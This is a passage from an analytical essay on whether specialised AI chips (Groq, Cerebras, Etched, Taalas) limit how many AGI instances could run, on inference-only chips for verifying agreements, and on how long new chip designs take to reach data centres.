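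Groq's chips are built for inference. They keep the model in fast memory on the chip, so the arithmetic circuits spend little time waiting for weights. The latest can fetch 150 terabytes per second, about 45 times as much as an H100. But this memory takes up a lot of space, and Groq's original chip had only 230 megabytes of it. Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights would fill nearly 2,200 of those chips, compared with seven H100s. Nvidia agreed in December 2025 to license Groq's technology, reportedly for $20 billion, and unveiled the Groq 3 chip in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026).

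Cerebras makes each of its enormous chips from a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip. The company has trained models on these chips, but customers mainly want them for fast inference. Cerebras is now listed on the Nasdaq, and AMD has announced a joint inference system with it.

The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports that one user running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion weights, gets about 600 tokens per second from Groq and 2,000 from Cerebras. Both companies' chips can load a new model. These chips would be a poor choice for an AGI that needed a lot of memory for each instance.

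The start-up Etched planned a much more specialized chip, Sohu, that would run only transformers. In a 2024 statement, Etched said that Sohu could not run recurrent networks, the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 or the recommender models behind Instagram's ads. It also said that eight Sohu chips would process over 500,000 tokens per second with a 70-billion-weight Llama model and replace 160 H100s. Etched calculated that only 3.3% of an H100's transistors are in the circuits that multiply matrices.

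Much of the rest of an H100 is memory and wiring that a transformer chip also needs, so that percentage exaggerates the waste. The speed of 500,000 tokens per second is also less impressive than it looks, because it almost certainly includes input tokens. If they were all output, each chip would have had to work about 150 times as fast as an H100's peak. Each request in Etched's benchmark had 2,048 tokens to read and 128 to write, so if the figure does include input, the eight chips would write about 29,000 tokens per second.

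Etched admitted that its chips would be useless if another architecture replaced transformers. It later switched to inference chips that support a variety of architectures (Deutscher, *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*, 2026). By June 2026 its systems were running Mamba as well as several transformers (The Next Web, *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street*, 2026). Mamba is one of the state-space models that Etched had named in 2024 as a threat to its business. Etched announced in *From Zero to One* (2026) that it had delivered its first rack, to the trading firm Jane Street, in the summer of 2026. The transformer-only version of Sohu seems never to have reached customers.

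Taalas, a Toronto start-up, went further and built a model's weights into the chip. Its engineers told The Next Platform (2026) that a single transistor can store a four-bit weight and multiply by it. The company's first chip, HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B. Bajic says in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that HC1 generates 17,000 tokens per second for one user, nearly ten times the previous best. He also says it costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. Taalas had to compress the weights so heavily that the model's answers got somewhat worse.

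The gain in the number of instances is probably smaller than the gain in speed. At a tenth of its peak speed, an H100 running a model this size would generate a total of about 6,000 tokens per second across many users. If an HC1 can generate no more than 17,000 tokens per second in total, it replaces about three H100s. The savings in cost and power would then matter more for the size of an AGI population.

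An HC1 can run only the model built into it, so switching to a new model requires a new chip. Its owner can adjust the built-in model with a small set of extra weights. Taalas says it has to change only two of the chip's more than 100 layers for each new model, and that this takes about two months. Its next chip, HC2, is for models of about 20 billion weights, according to SiliconANGLE. A model with a trillion weights would therefore need about 50 chips, each built to hold a different part of the model.

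AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*).

### How much of the stock is specialised

Nearly all installed chips are still fairly flexible. Nvidia made a little over 60% of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025, and most of the rest came from Google and Amazon. The shares below are rough estimates for late 2026.

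| Class | Share of AI computing power | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs (Nvidia, AMD) | about 65% | falling slowly |
| TPUs, Trainium and Huawei's Ascend | about 35% | rising slowly |
| Groq, Cerebras and Etched | under 1% | rising fast |
| Transformer-only chips | close to zero | no clear product |
| Single-model chips (Taalas) | close to zero | may rise from 2027 |

The table leaves out CPUs because they add so little. Epoch AI's count of AI chips also excludes Cerebras, Etched and Taalas, so the 40 million H100e of late 2026 include almost no chips tied to one architecture.

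Orders give some idea of how fast the third row could grow. Etched has signed contracts worth more than $1 billion, according to The Next Web, but that is about 0.1% of what the world is spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of capacity from Cerebras by 2028. Etched hopes to produce chips in 2027 that together need roughly a gigawatt of power, whereas all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 gigawatts.

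The mix could still change quickly because so much of the stock is new. If computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, 62% of the computing power running at the end of 2027 will be less than a year old. If a quarter of this new capacity were TPUs and half of those were inference versions, the inference versions would make up about 8% of the world's stock.

Even if half of the world's chips could run only transformers and the AGI wasn't one, the number of AGIs would only halve, a small change compared with the uncertainty about how much computing power an AGI needs. The number would fall tenfold only if nine-tenths of the chips couldn't run the AGI. That is unlikely while AI companies use half or more of their compute for research, because researchers need chips that can run algorithms that haven't been invented yet.

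### Whether buyers will give up flexibility

Etched's argument for specialisation depends on the size of the market. In its 2024 statement, it said that developing a chip takes years and costs $50–100 million. Few companies would pay that for a small gain, but if running one kind of model costs $10 billion, a 1% improvement is enough to pay for the chip. Etched also pointed out that the best language models had kept nearly the same design since GPT-2 in 2019, and that a company is less likely to try a new design when a single training run costs billions.

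The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital writes in *Partnering with Etched* that building systems specifically for inference is now the consensus, but as an investor in Etched it has an interest in saying so. Better evidence is that Nvidia and AMD, which both make most of their AI revenue from flexible chips, have each paid billions for specialised technology.

The opposite forecast is that buyers will keep paying for flexibility because models change faster than chips wear out. A GPU can work for five years or more. Llama 3.1 8B was 19 months old and far behind the best models when Taalas unveiled a chip for it. Flexible chips are also easier to rent out or put to other uses. SpaceX could rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic only because chips that had run Grok could also run Claude, and Meta can move a GPU between its language models and its recommender systems.

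But a very cheap chip doesn't need to last long. If Taalas is right that its hardware costs a twentieth as much for the same work, a chip that lasts three months is as good a purchase as a GPU that lasts five years. Such a chip is most likely to be worth buying for a small model that does the same simple job for a long time. The developer of a frontier model would also have to pay for dozens of chip designs, then throw the chips away when the next model came out.

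Etched had more reason than almost anyone to build only for the transformer, but it still decided to support other architectures. Other companies are therefore unlikely to copy the original Sohu chip for now. Chips that do only inference but can load many kinds of model have better prospects. Hardwired chips will probably work alongside GPUs instead of replacing them. For example, AMD (2026) plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs.

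### What Bitcoin miners kept

Bitcoin mining is the extreme case of specialisation. Bitcoin miners guess numbers, as Ethereum's did, and test each guess by running it through a function called SHA-256 twice. The function stays the same, so miners can safely buy chips that compute nothing else. According to Etched, after these chips came out in 2014, throwing a GPU away was cheaper than mining Bitcoin with it.

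By late 2025 the world's Bitcoin miners were making about 10^21 attempts per second. Each attempt takes roughly 5,000 simple operations, so their chips did about 5 × 10^24 operations per second, over a hundred times the combined peak speed of the 40 million H100e of late 2026. None of this capacity can run AI, because the chips can't multiply matrices or load another program, unlike the graphics cards that mined Ethereum. They therefore add zero to the formula for the number of instances.

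When Bitcoin companies moved into AI, they kept their sites and electricity supply but brought in new machines. In June 2024, the American Bitcoin mining company Core Scientific agreed to provide about 200 megawatts for GPUs belonging to the cloud company CoreWeave. It planned to move its mining machines to other sites, start rebuilding in the second half of 2024 and have the new capacity working in the first half of 2025. CoreWeave paid for the work in advance, and Core Scientific agreed to repay about $300 million of the cost through lower fees.

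The Australian company IREN moved faster at its mining sites in British Columbia. In September 2025 it ordered about 12,400 GPUs for $674 million to replace mining machines, and it aimed to have them in service by the end of March 2026. The GPUs and other equipment, at roughly $54,000 per GPU, were the main expense.

If AI chips became as specialised as Bitcoin chips, a new algorithm would leave their owners in the same position. They would have power and buildings ready, but would have to wait for new chips.

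### Chips that could run an AGI but not train one

Some proposals for international agreements would make chips less flexible on purpose. Suppose governments agreed to stop training more powerful models but wanted to keep using existing ones. A promise not to train would be hard to check, because a company can switch ordinary chips from inference to training within an hour. If its chips could only do inference, the company would have to bring in different ones. That would take longer, and inspectors might notice.

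*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists inference-only chips among the mechanisms that developers would need to start work on early. Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do it very soon, given enough political will and physical access to data centres. But they say most of the technical methods they review still need years of research.

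Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about restricting the connections between chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry the text that users send and receive, but not the updates that chips exchange in a large training run. They think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need to visit and monitor the site, but would not need to see the company's code.

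A rough calculation shows why this could work. If each of the 128 chips writes 1,000 tokens per second at four bytes per token, the group sends out about half a megabyte per second, so a link of one megabyte per second would be enough. In ordinary training, groups working on a model with a trillion weights would have to exchange about two terabytes of updates at every step, which would take 23 days over that link.

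Some training would still be possible under the limit. In 90 days at 40% of peak speed, 128 H100s could do about 4 × 10^23 operations, slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Developers have also found ways to exchange updates less often and to compress them. If they could cut the traffic a thousandfold, the 23 days would shrink to about half an hour. Scher and Thiergart list progress in this kind of distributed training as one of the main difficulties for verification.

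It is doubtful that today's inference chips would satisfy such an agreement, because many of them could probably be used for training. Working backwards through a model to adjust its weights is mostly matrix multiplication, just like running it, so a chip that can multiply matrices and change what is in its memory can do the basic work, though perhaps slowly. Cerebras's chips already do both training and inference. Training is harder on Groq's chips because each has so little memory. A model with a trillion weights can require 16 terabytes during training for the weights and other saved values, which would fill about 70,000 of Groq's original chips. Only a chip like Taalas's, with the weights built in, makes it physically impossible to train a new model in place of the old one.

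Reinforcement learning creates another gap. Inference-only chips could legally run the model on practice problems and send its attempts to a smaller, hidden cluster that trains on them. If generating the attempts would otherwise take ten-sixteenths of the hidden cluster's time, as in the earlier example, the cluster could do about 2.7 times as much training.

Even a perfect ban on training would not stop anyone from running an AGI that already existed, because these chips are built to run finished models. A group of 128 H100-sized chips has about 10 terabytes of memory, enough for a model much larger than Kimi K2.6, and a copy running on one group needs little communication with other groups. The restriction might even leave more chips available for copies, since their owners couldn't use them for research. Byrnes expects AGI to keep learning as it works, and an AGI like that might run less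 well on these chips.

To limit the number of copies, governments would have to control inference too. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. Chips with an approved model built in would be a stricter measure, because a new AGI couldn't run on them. But every improvement to the approved model would also require new chips.

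## How long new chips would take

If an AGI runs too badly on every chip its owner can rent, someone has to make better ones. Existing factories can make a new chip design in one to two years if the design uses a familiar kind of memory and fits into existing data centres. A new manufacturing process or a new kind of memory would take much longer.

### From a design to a working chip

Chip designers write code that describes what each circuit computes and stores at every tick of the chip's clock. They test the code in simulation, then use software to turn it into a layout, which gives the exact position of every transistor and wire. They send the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes a set of masks, which work like stencils, and uses them to print the circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers.

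*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) says that a chip usually takes 18 to 36 months to reach tape-out, with hundreds of engineers and a cost of over $400 million. Some projects are much faster. Google designed, made and deployed its first TPU in data centres in 15 months, but that chip was simple by today's standards. It used ordinary memory and a manufacturing process that was already a few years old.

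The best recent example is Jalapeño, an LLM inference chip that OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) reports that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which OpenAI believes is a record for an advanced high-performance chip. By June 2026, samples were running an OpenAI model in the lab at the intended speed and power, and OpenAI planned to deploy the first chips by the end of the year.

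The nine months from initial design to tape-out cover less than half of the project. Maginative's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips* reports that the two companies had already worked together for 18 months by October 2025, so the first deployment will come about 32 months after that work began. Samples that were running in June 2026 must have taped out by about February, which puts the start of the initial design no later than about May 2025. Counted from then, the project still takes at least 19 months.

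The table gives rough times for a chip that uses an existing manufacturing process. The times for testing and packaging are guesses.

| Step | Fast project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| Design, up to tape-out | 9 months | 18–36 months |
| Making the first samples | 4 months | 5 months |
| Testing the samples | 2 months | 3 months |
| Making wafers in volume | 3 months | 4 months |
| Packaging the chips with their memory | 1 month | 2 months |
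| Delivery and installation | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| **Total** | **about 20 months** | **3 to 4½ years** |

Software adds little to the total, because programmers can start with simulations of the chip and then use the samples.

A mistake in the design can add months, because the company must wait for another batch of wafers. It must also buy new masks, and Krishna and colleagues estimate that a set for TSMC's newest process costs more than $30 million. Making a 3-nanometre wafer takes 1,500 to 2,000 steps over three to four months, according to Meishi Journal's *3奈米晶圓廠建廠時程大解密*. Changing only a few layers is quicker, which is why Taalas needs only two months to build a new model into its chip.

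A company in a hurry could order wafers in volume before testing any samples. This would save about six months if the design worked, but the company would have to throw the wafers away if it didn't.

### What factories can switch to

A chip factory, or fab, can make any design that follows the rules of its manufacturing process. A new design needs new masks but uses the same machines. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Newman, 2026) lists this flexibility among the reasons AI grew so fast after ChatGPT came out, since fabs could move capacity from other chips to GPUs.

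Existing fabs have much more capacity than AI uses. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, could reach 180,000 3-nanometre wafers a month by early in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026). If each wafer yielded 50 chips as fast as an H100, a year's output would be 108 million H100e, more than three times the AI chip sales expected for 2026. Phones and PCs use much of this capacity. OpenAI's Jalapeño is a 3-nanometre chip, as TrendForce notes, so OpenAI didn't have to wait for a new process.

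An AGI's developer would therefore need to outbid other customers for wafers, which may be hard. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity as one of the biggest limits on AI in 2026. TSMC is already converting machines from its older 5-nanometre process to make more 3-nanometre chips, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*.

Building a new fab is far slower. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says it takes two to three years, plus one to two more to reach full production, SemiWiki reports. Epoch AI estimates four to five years for a new cutting-edge fab and about two for a major upgrade of an old one. For an upgrade, the machines alone take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Fabs already under construction could still help, because they can make chips designed after construction began. TSMC expects to start volume production at a new 3-nanometre fab in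 Taiwan in the first half of 2027 and at another in Arizona later that year.

After the wafers are finished, a packaging plant joins each AI chip to stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Packaging capacity has also been scarce. The research firm TrendForce expects TSMC to expand capacity for CoWoS, its main packaging method, by more than 60% by 2027, but thinks this will ease the shortage only slightly, according to I-Connect007. Some of the extra capacity is coming from a former LCD factory that TSMC bought in August 2024. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* forecasts that the plant will package over 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026, which means that converting even an existing building would take about two years.

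Memory makers changed their products faster. HBM is made of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of PCs and phones, and in 2025 and 2026 manufacturers moved part of their DRAM production to AI products. Micron, one of the three biggest, announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling Crucial memory to consumers by the end of February to supply larger customers. The shift is good evidence that a factory can move between related products within a year if the new product's price is high enough. But it added few new production lines, and SemiAnalysis still found memory capacity too small for the demand from AI.

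If AGI needs a new kind of memory, developing it could take years. AMD began developing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2008, and the first graphics card to use it went on sale in 2015. Designers could avoid such a wait by putting existing fast memory on the chip itself, as Groq does, but a large model would then need thousands of chips.

### Getting the chips into data centres

A new site needs buildings, an electricity substation and cooling, which took about nine months at xAI's Colossus and at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Installing the chips took another two to three months. xAI finished the first part of Colossus in 122 days, but Epoch AI gives one to two years as the usual range for a large data centre. A big power plant takes two to three years.

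New chips can go into data centres that already have power, cooling and networks, so the owner may only have to wait for installation, which has become much quicker. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that its hardware started earning money about three months after delivery. By late 2025 this had fallen to "within weeks", according to Epoch AI.

The owner could run many more AGIs by replacing only a small share of the chips. Suppose AGI runs on the 40 million H100e of late 2026 with a 100-fold efficiency loss. If a new design had no such loss, 400,000 H100e of the new chips could run as many AGIs as the whole existing stock. At 50 chips per wafer, TSMC's 3-nanometre fabs could start making that many in a day and a half.

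Replacing most existing AI chips would take years. OpenAI and Broadcom planned to deploy 10 gigawatts of their chips between the second half of 2026 and the end of 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-develop 10GW of custom AI chips*. That is about a third of the power needed by all AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

### How much AI has shortened chip design

In chip design, AI has made the biggest difference to narrow, repetitive tasks. Whenever Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw a library of 2,500 to 3,000 small standard circuits. This used to take eight engineers about ten months, and an AI system now does it overnight on one GPU, according to Tom's Hardware (*Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*). Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, says some circuits designed by AI are 20% or 30% better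 than human ones, but that AI is still a long way from designing a processor alone.

AI agents can already design small chips from start to finish:

- **March 2026:** Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, gave their agent a 219-word description of a simple processor. It produced a layout ready for tape-out in 12 hours. The processor would be about as fast as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011.
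- **May 2026:** A new version of the agent spent 80 hours on an accelerator that compresses an LLM's key-value cache and computes with the compressed data. The agent laid the design out for a rewirable chip (FPGA) and tested it in simulation.
- **2026:** Architect Labs, a start-up, says its AI designed and tested a complete inference chip called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification by two human engineers. Redwood runs on an FPGA, according to Wallstreetcn's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*.
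- **November 2026:** *ChipOmni* (2026) describes an agent that turned a plain-language specification into the layout of a small processor with memory and other parts. The layout passed the final checks without human help.

These chips are tiny. The accelerator from May would cover about 6 square millimetres in an older manufacturing process, whereas an H100 covers about 800. None of the four projects included testing whether a manufactured chip worked.

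AI agents look less capable on benchmarks. In *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026), six agents had to turn specifications into layouts, and only 25% of their digital designs and 35% of their analog designs met the requirements. The best agent in a test by Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*.

*AIChipBench* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tested four agents on writing the code for chips that run small LLMs. The best two scored about 25 out of 100. Many of the failures were hard to notice, because a chip can store a wrong value in its memory and still produce the right words for several more steps. Of 69 designs that had passed, 45 failed when retested with new texts and conditions. A chip company may need new masks to fix bugs like these, whereas a software company can release an update.

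Checking, which Dally calls the "long pole", is also the slowest part of design for human engineers. More AI workers would help to write tests and trace faults, but the tests would still take time to run. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, one full check of a fairly small design took 162 minutes, so an agent could run at most four in its 12 hours. When the test results included exactly where the first wrong value was stored, the time needed for each successful design fell from 13.4 hours to 6.5.

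For complete commercial chips, Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that AI is cutting design time from 18–24 months to under a year. OpenAI used its own models to speed up parts of the design of its Jalapeño chip, though it doesn't say how much time they saved. An AGI would presumably do better than these systems, since by definition it could do nearly everything a skilled chip engineer does.

Even if design took no time, the other steps in a fast project would take more than ten months. Better planning might shorten the queues between those steps, but it can't greatly shorten the months of printing, etching and coating that each wafer needs, or the delivery time for new factory machines.

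### Three paths compared

How much time would an AGI's owner lose if the existing chips were a poor fit? The answer depends on these assumptions:

1. The first AGI works at the end of 2026, when 40 million H100e are running. Each instance needs 10^14 FLOP/s, so a chip that suits the algorithm runs ten instances per H100e.
2. The world's stock of AI chips doubles every year. That is slower than its recent growth, because spending probably can't keep up.
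3. The developer can use a tenth of the stock after one month, and half of it from month 12 onwards.
4. Designing a better-suited chip takes 12 months, or 6 if AGIs help. Making, testing and installing it takes another 12 months either way.
5. Over the following year, the new design's share of all the AI chips entering service rises steadily from zero to half, then stays there. The developer gets all of them.

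On the first path, existing chips run the AGI with no efficiency loss. On the second, they run it with a 100-fold loss while the developer has better chips made. On the third, the AGI has worked only on a few prototype chips in a laboratory, and existing chips are useless for it.

| Path | After 1 month | After 12 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chips, no loss | 40 million | 400 million | 1.6 billion |
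| Existing chips with a 100-fold loss, then new ones | 400,000 | 4 million | 790 million |
| New chips only | a few | a few | 450 million |

A 100-fold loss greatly reduces the population in the first year, but by the end of the third year the population is half what it would have been with no loss. The second path overtakes the third path mainly because AGIs help with the design. If they saved no time, the second path would end with about 460 million instances.

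The figures in the last column are based on the optimistic assumption that the new chips would not need a new fab. If they did, they would not arrive until after month 36. The second path would then have only 16 million instances, and the third would still have a few.

The poorly suited chips could still run plenty of AGI instances to work as engineers. After one month, each of the 400,000 instances would occupy ten H100e, which would rent for about $27 an hour. A thousand instances working around the clock could do the work of 3,000 people working eight-hour days, several times the size of a normal chip design team. Renting the chips for those thousand instances would cost about $120 million over six months, less than a third of the usual cost of developing an advanced chip.

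If the other 399,000 rewrote the algorithm and cut the loss to 10-fold within a year, the population at month 12 would be 40 million, six months before the first new chips went into service.
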